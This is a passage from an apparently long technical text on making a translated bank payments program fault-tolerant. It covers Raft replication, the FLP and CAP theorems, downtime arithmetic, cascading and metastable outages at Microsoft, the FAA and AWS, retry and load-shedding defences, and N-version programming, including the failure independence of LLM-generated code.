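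Raft keeps a committed payment through a change of leader by restricting how servers vote. A server votes only once in each term, and only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own. The more up-to-date log is the one whose last entry has the later term or, if the terms are equal, the longer one. E votes for D, but B and C refuse because they hold entry 101 and D doesn't, so D has two votes and needs three. B times out next, starts term 6 and wins the votes of C, D and E. D could not have won, because any three of the five servers include at least one that holds entry 101 and would refuse.

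E still has to catch up. B sends it a new entry, number 102, and identifies entry 101 as the one before. E rejects the new entry because it has no entry 101. B goes back one entry at a time until it reaches entry 98, which both logs contain, and sends everything after that. The same procedure repairs A when it restarts. Suppose A had accepted one more payment just before the crash, as its own entry 102, and had not sent it to any other machine. That entry conflicts with B's entry 102, so A deletes it. The customer who sent the deleted payment is still waiting for confirmation and will probably try again.

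A new leader must not treat an entry from an earlier term as committed merely because a majority of servers hold it, a rule that is easy to get wrong. Ongaro and Ousterhout give a sequence of crashes after which a later leader overwrites such an entry. The new leader has to commit an entry from its own term first, which also commits everything before it. A program that breaks this rule would work correctly almost all the time, but could lose a confirmed payment after such a sequence of crashes.

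Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server cluster to measure how long it took to replace. When all the servers had the same timeout, they kept standing for election at the same time and splitting the vote, so choosing a leader consistently took more than ten seconds. With just 5 milliseconds of random variation in the timeouts, the median outage was 287 milliseconds, and with 50 milliseconds of variation, the longest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds. Timeouts of 12 to 24 milliseconds cut the average to 35 milliseconds, but shorter ones set off needless elections. These servers exchanged messages in about 15 milliseconds, and a cluster with servers in distant cities needs longer timeouts because its messages take longer to arrive.

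Reads need separate care, because a leader may not detect for a while that the others have replaced it. A balance read from such a leader may leave out the latest payments. In Raft's original remedy, the leader contacts a majority before answering each read, which is slow. Leases are faster, but *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) reports that leases in the TiDB database cause ten seconds of unavailability after an election.

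Davis and colleagues use the log as the lease. A leader may answer reads without consulting the followers for a fixed time after its newest committed entry, and a new leader commits nothing until its predecessor's last entry is older than that. In the meantime, the new leader collects payments, copies them to the followers, and answers any read that does not depend on entries whose status is still unclear. In their test, 99% of reads succeeded immediately after the change of leader. The method relies on clocks with a known maximum error, which Raft's log replication does not need.

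### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two famous theorems set limits to all such protocols, and people often quote both as if they proved more than they do.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves the FLP theorem: no protocol can guarantee that a group of computers will agree on a single value, 0 or 1, if one of them may stop without warning. The theorem assumes that every message eventually arrives, but with no limit on the delay. It also assumes that the computers may run at any speed, make no random choices, and have no clocks, so they can't use timeouts. The proof shows that some starting state leaves both values possible, and that delaying messages in the right way can always lead from one undecided state to another, so the computers may never decide.

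The theorem shows that such endless delays are possible, not that they are likely or that the computers will reach conflicting decisions. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results do not show the problem to be unsolvable in practice, and they pointed to more realistic timing assumptions and to protocols that finish with probability 1. Raft, which uses timeouts and randomness, guarantees safety whatever the timing but does not guarantee liveness. If messages are slow or clocks are wrong, it may go without a leader for a time, but its logs stay consistent.

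The CAP theorem (for consistency, availability and partition tolerance) limits what a service can guarantee during a *partition*, a network fault that splits the servers into groups that can't reach each other. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) defines consistency as behaviour like that of a single copy, so that a read which begins after a write has finished returns the new value or a later one. It counts a service as available only if every working server answers every request it receives. No service can guarantee both if the network may lose messages, even if the servers have clocks. To see why, suppose a customer changes a value in one group of servers, and someone then reads it from a second group that has no connection to the first. The second group has not received the change, so it must either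 return the old value or not answer.

Nobody can choose a network that never fails, so the familiar summary "pick two out of three" is misleading. In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) also points out that availability in the theorem has little to do with measured uptime. When a partition cuts off two of the five payments servers, the other three can still serve everyone who can reach them, but the cluster counts as unavailable because the two isolated servers can't accept payments. A server that takes a week to answer counts as available, since the definition sets no deadline. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a consistent service with 99.999% uptime, although during a partition the isolated servers have to turn customers away or risk wrong balances.

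### How much downtime the copies remove

The payments program's server is down for a fraction *u* = 2/1,002, or about 0.002, of the time. If failures are independent, the probability that two particular servers are down at the same moment is *u* × *u*. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a pair with perfect failover is down for about 2.1 minutes a year.

Suppose 1% of failovers do not work. In those cases customers wait for the full repair, which adds 1% of a single server's 17.5 hours of downtime, or about 10.5 minutes. That is five times the downtime from double failures.

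| Arrangement | The service is down when | Fraction of time | Downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | It is down | *u* | 17.5 hours |
| Pair, perfect failover | Both are down | *u*² | 2.1 minutes |
| Pair, 1% of failovers do not work | Both are down, or failover has not worked | *u*² + 0.01*u* | 12.6 minutes |
| Three replicas, majority needed | Two or three are down | 3*u*²(1 − *u*) + *u*³ | 6.3 minutes |
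| Five replicas, majority needed | Three or more are down | 10*u*³(1 − *u*)² + 5*u*⁴(1 − *u*) + *u*⁵ | 2.5 seconds |

Three replicas have more downtime than the perfect pair because losing any two of them stops the service, and there are three possible pairs. The third server protects against split brain, and a perfect pair is hard to build without that protection. Three replicas are down for 6.3 minutes a year, slightly more than the 5.3 minutes allowed by the FAA's 99.999% availability requirement for safety-critical services.

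Real systems do worse than these figures, partly because switching takes time. If the active server crashes eight or nine times a year, a 30-second switch adds more than four minutes of downtime to the perfect pair's 2.1 minutes. Even elections that take 0.3 seconds would roughly double the downtime of the five replicas. Leader changes are also common. Davis and colleagues report that half of the roughly 200,000 replica groups in MongoDB's cloud service hold an election in any given week, and that half of these elections are unplanned. Each group therefore has about one unplanned election every four weeks, although not every one means that a server crashed.

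The assumption that replicas fail independently is the weaker one. Replicas often share a power supply, a network, an administrator or a faulty update, and failover can spread a failure by overloading the remaining servers. If 1% of crashes took down all the replicas together, those crashes would add 10.5 minutes of downtime a year, regardless of the number of replicas. The five-replica service's annual downtime would rise from 2.5 seconds to more than ten minutes. The 2.5-second figure therefore does not predict the downtime of five copies of one translated program.

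### What replication demands of translated code

Suppose the original payments program kept the account balances in memory and handled one request at a time. The translation does the same, and its outputs match the original's in every comparison. To improve availability, the bank starts a second copy on another server and divides the requests between them. An account holds 100, and two withdrawals of 80 arrive together, one at each copy. Each copy reads a balance of 100 and allows the withdrawal. The customer has taken out 160, though neither server has failed and both copies behave exactly like the original.

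The program needs several changes before it can run safely on more than one machine. First, the balances have to move from each copy's memory into a store that both copies share. Even then, both copies can read 100 from the store before either writes the new balance of 20.

The check and the subtraction must therefore become one command, "withdraw 80 from this account", and all commands must be put in a single order. The first withdrawal then leaves 20, and the second fails the check. Liskov also uses a bank example to show that if a replicated service offers only reads and writes of stored values, the application has to keep simultaneous requests from interfering with each other, whereas a service that replicates whole operations such as "withdraw" does this itself. A database transaction can also prevent the interference by locking the account from the read until the write.

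If every replica executes the commands, the program's logic must not use the local clock or generate random numbers. Suppose an account has a daily withdrawal limit. One replica processes a withdrawal just before midnight and refuses it because the customer has reached the limit. Another processes the same command a moment later, when the new day has begun, and allows it. From then on the two replicas hold different balances. COBOL programs routinely read the system date, and a faithful translation into Java does too. To prevent this, the leader should read the clock once and write the date into the command before adding it to the log. It should do the same with random numbers, exchange rates from another system and anything else that could differ between replicas.

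Finally, each request needs a unique identifier, as with the broken database connection described earlier, so that a retry after a leader's crash does not repeat a payment. *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (Ousterhout, 2020) describes how this works with replicas. The client numbers its requests and reuses the number when it retries. The servers store the latest number they have processed for each client, together with the reply, and answer a repeated request with the stored reply. This record must be replicated, because a record held only in the leader's memory would be lost when the leader crashed. Liskov adds that a client that restarts must use higher numbers than before, or the servers will treat its new requests as old ones and ignore them.

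With all four changes, the withdrawal looks like this:

```
withdraw(id, date, account, amount):
    if id is in replies:
        return replies[id]
    if date is later than account.day:
        account.day = date
        account.withdrawn = 0
    if amount <= account.balance
       and account.withdrawn + amount <= account.limit:
        account.balance = account.balance - amount
        account.withdrawn = account.withdrawn + amount
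        replies[id] = "approved"
    else:
        replies[id] = "refused"
    return replies[id]
```

The function changes balances but sends no money, because otherwise each of the five replicas would send the payment. Only the leader should send approved payments to the clearing house. Since the leader may crash just after sending one, its successor must be able to send it again with the same identifier, and the clearing house must ignore duplicates.

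Some services can skip one of these changes. If ordinary servers run the business logic and a replicated database stores the results, each command runs on only one server and the replicas receive its outcome, so a local clock can't make them diverge. The other three are still necessary.

### Generating the replication layer or reusing one

The bank could have a model write the replication layer as well as the business logic, but replication code is unusually hard to get right. Ongaro and Ousterhout's version of Raft has only about 2,000 lines, which a model can produce in minutes, yet Ousterhout warns students who write their own, "Every tiny detail matters."

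In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-6.1 Sol, the code of an existing fast protocol and asked it to find faster ones in 20 rounds. The agent rewrote the whole protocol each round. The best version was about 8% faster on average than the original, but versions from rounds 3 to 14 could stop serving clients even when a majority of the replicas had survived. The defects were in client registration, data transfer during recovery and connection handling, not in the protocol's central idea.

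The agent was optimizing for speed, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well it would implement Raft from a good description. To address the defects, Burgelin and colleagues gave their own agent several aids, including a reusable framework for communication and recovery. That agent then designed a protocol faster than the existing ones they compared it with, but they argue that the work still needs human experts in consensus.

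For a payments program, it is better to run the generated business logic on an established replication layer than to generate a new one. Established layers also have bugs, and Lim, of the testing company Antithesis, reports that the company found some in every Raft library it tested. But thousands of other installations have already exposed many of the faults in a widely used layer, whereas a newly generated one would face its first real network failures while handling the bank's money. The bank would have reason to build its own only if no existing product met its needs, for instance if none were fast enough between distant sites.

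This division also makes the generated part easier to check. In the design Liskov describes, the replication layer calls the service's code, which never deals with the network, once for each command in the agreed order. The bank can then record a day's commands, run them through two copies of the generated program at different times of day, and compare every balance. An overlooked call to the clock is likely to show up as a difference in the balances.

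## How redundant systems fail all at once, and how the damage is contained

Failover can cause a *cascading failure*, in which one server's crash leads to the loss of the whole service. When a server stops, its work moves to the others, and if they were already busy, the extra work can stop them too.

Suppose the bank runs its payments program on ten identical servers. Each can handle 100 requests a second, and customers send 850 a second, so every server runs at 85% of its capacity. If one fails, the load on the other nine rises to 94%, which they can handle. If two fail, the load on the remaining eight rises to 106%. If overloaded servers crash, a third soon fails, and each crash adds load to the servers still running, which makes another crash more likely.

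| Servers left | Load on each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 85% |
| 9 | 94% |
| 8 | 106% |
| 7 | 121% |
| 6 | 142% |
| 5 | 170% |

In general, *n* servers can survive the loss of *k* only if their normal load is at most (*n* − *k*)/*n* of capacity. The ten servers would have to run at 80% or less to survive the loss of two.

### Why the service stays down

Many overloaded servers queue requests instead of crashing. The eight remaining servers handle 800 requests a second and receive 850, so the queue grows by 50 a second. After 16 seconds it holds 800 requests, and a new request waits one second. Suppose the customers' apps give up after one second and retry up to three times. From then on, the servers work at full speed on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, and within a few seconds retries raise the load from 850 to 3,400 attempts a second.

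When the two broken servers come back, all ten are working again. But they can handle only 1,000 attempts a second and 3,400 are arriving, so the queue keeps growing. It would have drained by itself if the servers had returned within the first 16 seconds. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this a *metastable failure*. A trigger pushes the system into overload, and a sustaining effect, in this case the retries, keeps it there after the trigger is gone.

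Restarting the servers empties the queue, but the waiting retries refill it within seconds. The operators have to reduce the inflow to fewer than 250 new requests a second, because each may turn into four attempts. That means turning away seven in ten customers, whom the ten servers could easily serve on a normal day, and then readmitting them gradually. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang and colleagues, 2022) attributes at least four of fifteen major AWS outages over a decade to this kind of failure. Retries sustained the failure in more than half of the incidents studied.

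### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, receives its traffic through a large fleet of gateway servers around the world. On 12 November 2026, most of them stopped responding. According to Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026), the cause was a latent defect in Windows that affected only the configuration these gateways used. The defect was exposed when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers that combination to be within normal operating limits, and it would have done no harm without the defect.

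*Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (Information Age, 2026) describes Microsoft's earlier, preliminary report, which gives more detail on the mechanism. The defect was introduced in July by an update meant to fix another problem. Microsoft released the update in stages over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests had missed the defect because Microsoft ran them only on older, weaker hardware, which was less susceptible. Under certain loads, the defect caused *lock contention*, in which many tasks wait for the same locked resource. Requests piled up until the server stopped responding.

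Microsoft had two independent gateway systems of different designs for redundancy. When Teams had trouble about 15 hours before the outage, it switched from one to the other, as intended, which put its load on the system with the defect. Nearly 14% of that system's capacity was out of service, which by itself raises the load on the remaining servers by about 16%. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. When the first servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their users to servers that were still working. Those servers had the same defect, and the added load made them more likely to trigger it. In less than two hours, over 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

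Microsoft had also divided its infrastructure into "capacity units" to keep a failure in one from spreading to others. According to Information Age, a separate issue prevented these barriers from stopping the cascade. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) also lists a failed containment system among the causes.

The outage looks at least partly metastable. Servers that engineers restarted became unresponsive again as soon as they received traffic. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, many hours past the American peak. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic measurements from the network-monitoring company Kentik, concludes that retries by email programs delayed the recovery. Tsai's *Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces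 a status message showing that engineers used the recovery method described above. They isolated part of the infrastructure, restarted it and let traffic back in to check that it stayed up, before trying the same elsewhere.

Some customers were affected for less than the full 23 hours and 50 minutes. Kentik's data show traffic back to normal after almost 18 hours, and Redmond (2026), whose own organisation was affected, reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that its outage also lasted nearly 18 hours. A customer affected for the full period used up nearly three years' worth of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows. No evidence has emerged that AI-written code played a role.

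### The US air traffic network, 13 November 2026

The next afternoon, a fault in one network disrupted air traffic control across most of the United States. Officials saw no link to the Microsoft outage and no sign of a cyberattack, according to Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*. The network carries radar data and radio traffic between controllers and pilots. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, it became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which mainly handle aircraft at high altitude. The government stopped all departures until 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, but cautions that the stop did not directly cause them all.

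The FAA describes a flood of roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. An ordinary web server can handle that rate, but the FAA believes the flood overwhelmed its ageing equipment. Investigators traced it to two possible sources, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. When L3Harris blocked traffic from both, the network settled.

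The parties disagree about why the router flooded the network:

- L3Harris, which runs the network for the FAA, says that two types of router were incompatible, and that moving a circuit from copper to fibre made the clash worse. It has asked the manufacturer for a software change.
- The router's maker, Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer".
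- FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the cause was the installation of a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).
- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators the next day that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly, so that data went round in a loop, and had monitored the network inadequately. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy also admitted the FAA's own oversight had been too weak.

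These accounts disagree more about who is to blame than about what went wrong. They could all be true, since a router can follow its settings exactly, clash with an older model because of those settings, and cause more trouble on a bad line. The FAA does not seem to regard El Dorado as a case of one bad device, because it switched off the broadcasting function on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones. Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's pre-deployment testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomes the investigation but disputes Duffy's statement that it failed to hand over test logs.

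Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, lists spare transmitters and receivers among the FAA's backups. Switching to them seldom takes more than 60 seconds, according to the FAA's manual for pilots, which Scribner cites. These backups are meant for a broken radio. They can't restore a radar feed, and they help less when many centres have trouble at once. L3Harris has not explained why the flood spread so far, but the network let one remote site disturb 17 centres, so it was evidently a common cause of failure that duplicate radios did not remove.

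The FAA gave up availability to protect safety, much as a railway signal turns red when it fails. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The FAA allows its safety-critical services 5.3 minutes of downtime a year, so the stop would equal about 54 years of that allowance if all of it counted as downtime. None of the parties has suggested that AI-written code was involved.

### AWS, 19 and 20 October 2025

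In the AWS outage, the redundancy was in the automation that updated DNS, the internet's directory, as AWS describes in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs reach it by looking up its name in DNS to get the addresses of its load balancers. In the Northern Virginia region, software called the Planner regularly produced a new plan of which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied the plans. The copies ran independently in three groups of data centres so that updates would continue if one or two of them failed.

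Late on 19 October, the copies interfered with each other as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, started applying it, and then met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
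4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted plans much older than its own. One of those was the plan now in use, so every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to restore the record by hand. Step 3 is the fault Kleppmann described for leases. If the directory had checked a fencing token on each plan, an old plan could not have replaced a newer one. Using a single Enactor would also have prevented the race, but its crash would have stopped all updates.

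AWS restored the record at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the trouble began, but the consequences lasted until the afternoon. The system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, holds a lease on each server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had expired by the time DynamoDB came back, and the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It is a metastable failure, because the retries kept the system down after the database was repaired. Engineers had no prepared procedure for it. They restored the system by slowing the incoming work and restarting selected machines, and had recovered all the leases about three hours after DynamoDB came back.

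AWS attributes the outage to a race condition in the automation and does not mention AI-written code.

### Keeping a failure in one place

The *blast radius* of a failure is the share of users or work it can reach. One way to limit it is to divide the service into *cells*, complete copies that each serve a fixed group of customers and share as little as possible. If the bank splits its customers evenly among ten cells, a cell that collapses under load cuts off a tenth of them, provided its traffic does not move to the other nine.

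That proviso is hard to accept during an outage because the other cells seem to have room, but Microsoft's failure spread when traffic was sent to other capacity units. Working barriers between those units might have kept the outage regional. Dividing the FAA's network so that a site's messages could reach only the centres that needed them would have confined the flood. AWS's regions are similar to cells, so customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed.

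Cells need more hardware. A pool of ten servers can survive the loss of any one if it runs at up to 90% load, but five separate cells of two servers have to stay at or below 50% for the same protection. Cells also complicate the program, because a payment between customers in different cells has to change two databases together. All cells share the component that directs customers to them, so it has to be simple enough that it hardly ever fails. Cells don't contain a fault that occurs in every copy of the program at the same moment, such as a wrong calculation on the last day of the month.

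Limiting how much automation can change at once also reduces the damage. A rule that no update may leave a service without any address would probably have stopped the AWS outage at step 4. Health checks need a similar limit. They normally remove a server that responds slowly, but if all ten payments servers are slow because of overload, each removal adds to the load on the rest. A common safeguard is to stop removing servers once, say, a fifth are out, on the assumption that the fault lies elsewhere. AWS had this problem later the same day, when health checks gave fluctuating results and load balancers kept withdrawing working capacity. Engineers switched off the automatic failover, and AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer may remove. The drawback is a slower response to a real disaster. If fire destroys half the servers, a load balancer with this limit keeps sending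 customers to dead machines until a person overrides it.

### Keeping overload from feeding itself

A timeout limits how long a program waits for an answer that may never come. Timeouts work best if each request carries its deadline, because a server can then discard requests whose senders have stopped waiting. In the ten-server example, the servers would no longer spend time on expired requests. Such deadlines might have reduced the pile-up on Microsoft's gateways, though not the lock contention that started it. A timeout that is too short turns slow answers into failures and triggers needless retries. A payment that times out may or may not have gone through, so timeouts on payments are safe only with the unique identifiers described earlier.

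Retries do the most harm when every client repeats a failed request immediately. With *exponential backoff*, a client waits longer after each failure, perhaps one second, then two, then four, and adds a random amount so that clients that failed at the same time don't all retry at once. This spreads the attempts out but does not reduce their number. If new customers keep arriving and each makes four attempts, the load still eventually reaches 3,400 requests a second.

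A *retry budget* does reduce the number of retries. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes clients that stop retrying when retries exceed 10% of their requests. The payments servers would then receive at most 935 attempts a second, which ten servers can handle. If two servers were missing for a minute, the service would still fail for that minute, but it would recover on its own about a minute and a half after they returned. Some requests would fail that another attempt would have saved. Retry budgets in email programs would probably have shortened the Microsoft outage, but they are harder to introduce there because old versions stay on people's phones and computers for years.

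Generating services separately can multiply retries. If a bank splits an old program into three services that call one another and has a model write each one separately, a sensible-looking loop of four attempts in each can turn a single customer request into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. Each service passes its own tests, and comparison with the COBOL original doesn't expose the problem, just as it doesn't expose a missing rollback. Allowing retries at only one level, and configuring them in an established library or network proxy, is safer than scattering them through the generated code.

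A *circuit breaker* stops calls to a component that keeps failing. If the clearing house stops responding, payments servers that wait for it may have no capacity left even for balance enquiries. With a circuit breaker, once half of a server's last 20 calls have failed, the server rejects further calls immediately for 30 seconds, then lets one through as a trial. In the air traffic outage, L3Harris did something similar by hand when it blocked the two sites. An automatic rule that cut off any site sending far more connection attempts than usual could have acted within seconds. But it could also cut off a working radio site at a busy moment, so the threshold would need careful testing. In a bank, a breaker can also needlessly block all calls to a database when only one part of it is down.

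*Load shedding* means refusing excess requests before they join the queue. The eight remaining payments servers would accept 800 requests a second and refuse 50, so 94% of requests would succeed instead of almost none. AWS used a form of load shedding to rescue the EC2 system, and has said it will adjust the limit on incoming work according to the length of the queue. Someone has to decide which requests to refuse first, and a bank would probably turn away balance enquiries before wage payments. The limit must also match what the servers can handle. A limit based on Microsoft's load tests, which ran on older hardware, would not have accounted for the defect. A server should therefore judge its load by how long requests are waiting, and not only by a number fixed in advance.

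Spare capacity prevents the overload if it is already running. An eleventh payments server would keep the load at 94% after two had failed. Starting a replacement only when needed costs less, but recovery then depends on systems that may be part of the same outage. In October 2025, EC2 machines that were already running stayed healthy, while customers in the region who tried to start new ones got errors for hours. A service spread over three data centres that must survive the loss of one needs 50% more capacity than its peak load requires, because any two must be able to carry the full load. Even that much spare capacity might only have delayed the Microsoft outage, because the defect made servers stop responding under loads they should have been able to handle.

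## Failure independence: whether several generated versions protect against wrong code

Suppose the bank runs its translated payments program on five servers under Raft. The translation's only fault is that it rounds a fee of 0.375 to 0.38, where the COBOL original truncated it to 0.37. When such a payment arrives, all five replicas execute the same command and charge the same wrong fee. Raft has worked correctly, because it guarantees only that the replicas agree. A Byzantine protocol would not help either, because all five replicas agree on the wrong fee.

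### Common causes and the beta factor

The wrong fee is a common-cause failure, like the loss of most of Microsoft's email gateways to one Windows defect. The simplest way to include such failures in an availability estimate is the *beta-factor model*, which engineers use for redundant equipment in nuclear power and other industries. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures affect all the copies at once, and that the remaining 1 − β affect single copies independently.

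If *u* is again the fraction of time that one payments server is down, about 0.002, a pair with perfect failover is down for

β*u* + ((1 − β)*u*)²

If β is 5%, the first term is 52.5 minutes a year and the second is 1.9, so the pair is down for about 54 minutes a year instead of 2.

| Share of failures that hit every server | Downtime in a year, pair | Downtime in a year, five replicas |
|---|---|---|
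| 0% | 2.1 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| 1% | 12.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| 5% | 54 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 20% | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 100% | 17.5 hours | 17.5 hours |

Once β reaches a few per cent, extra replicas make almost no difference. Analysts can estimate β for machines from failure records, but the 5% here is only an illustration. For a repeatable fault in the translation, β is close to 100%, so the replicas have to differ to protect against wrong code. The model also counts only downtime, which excludes errors such as a service charging the wrong fee all month while it stays up.

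### Voting among different programs

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately from one specification. All versions run on every input, and a small program called the voter takes the majority answer. If each of three versions gets one payment in a thousand wrong (*p* = 0.001) and they fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about three in a million.

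Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates N-version programming to 1978 and explains that it stayed within safety-critical circles because N versions cost around N times as much as one. AI models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started to experiment with the technique again.

According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777, mainly because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure traced to a software design fault in the diverse systems, but they considered this weak evidence for diversity, since a single well-made version might have done as well.

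Enthusiasts also hoped that voting would let them use less reliable programs. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Generating the versions with AI models is a similar idea and depends on the same premise, that separately written programs fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program, taken from a simplified anti-missile system, had to check fifteen conditions on a set of radar points, such as whether some of them fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

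Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared their 241 results per input with those of another, heavily tested program.

The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply fewer than 130 inputs with joint failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

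About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Several students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as other students.

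Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, roughly an 18-fold improvement. If the same programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 500-fold. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

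### The defenders' reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students. As Knight and Leveson quote them, they argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, and that proper N-version programming, with enforced methods and thorough testing, would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment at UCLA, teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

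Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested independence statistically. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, so the versions differed mainly in how they were written down. A NASA experiment that used methods close to UCLA's, with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. In that experiment, voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

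Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger argument on independence, but their critics were right that voting can be worthwhile even when versions do not fail independently. One critic, Mark Joseph, also objected that the experiment counted a group as failing whenever most of its members were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of a flight-control computer, which must keep flying the aircraft, but a bank can hold a payment if the versions disagree and have a person review it.

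### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separation is not enough. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs a development process might produce that get input *x* wrong. For two programs picked separately, the chance that both get *x* wrong is θ(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that users send, this gives

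P(both wrong) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Some inputs are nearly always harder than others, so programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their developers had no contact.

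Suppose every version of the payments program handles 99% of payments correctly. The other 1% fall on awkward dates, and each version has a 30% chance of getting any one of them wrong. A single version is then wrong on 0.3% of all payments. If versions failed independently across all payments, two would both be wrong on 0.0009% of them. In fact, both are wrong on 0.09% (30% of 30% of 1%), which is a hundred times as many. A majority vote among three versions is wrong on 0.22% of payments, a modest improvement on the 0.3% for one version. If each version instead had a 60% chance of getting an awkward payment wrong, the majority would be wrong on 0.65% of payments, which is worse than the 0.6% for one version.

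Eckhardt and Lee's own example is less extreme. If versions fail on two inputs in ten thousand, and inputs vary in difficulty by an amount they thought plausible, a system needs 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

Developers can try to make different inputs hard for different versions. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions from different development methods, A and B. The covariance of θ for A and θ for B then replaces the variance of θ. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independence predicts.

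Generated code makes it feasible to measure θ for a real project, which nobody could do with human programmers because it would take dozens of teams. A bank could have a model translate one COBOL module 200 times, run every translation on the same inputs, and count how many give a different output from the original on each input. Repeating this with a second model would show whether the two models' translations tend to fail on the same inputs.

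### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reported a large experiment of this kind in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They kept 224 of 1,651 programming-contest problems, dropping those that were too easy, too hard or too short, and a few with more than one right answer. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust from three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five samples for each combination of problem, model, language and prompt gave about 200,000 programs.

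The team discarded the 41% that failed three basic tests. It ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 *edge cases*, which are inputs at the limits of what the problem allows.

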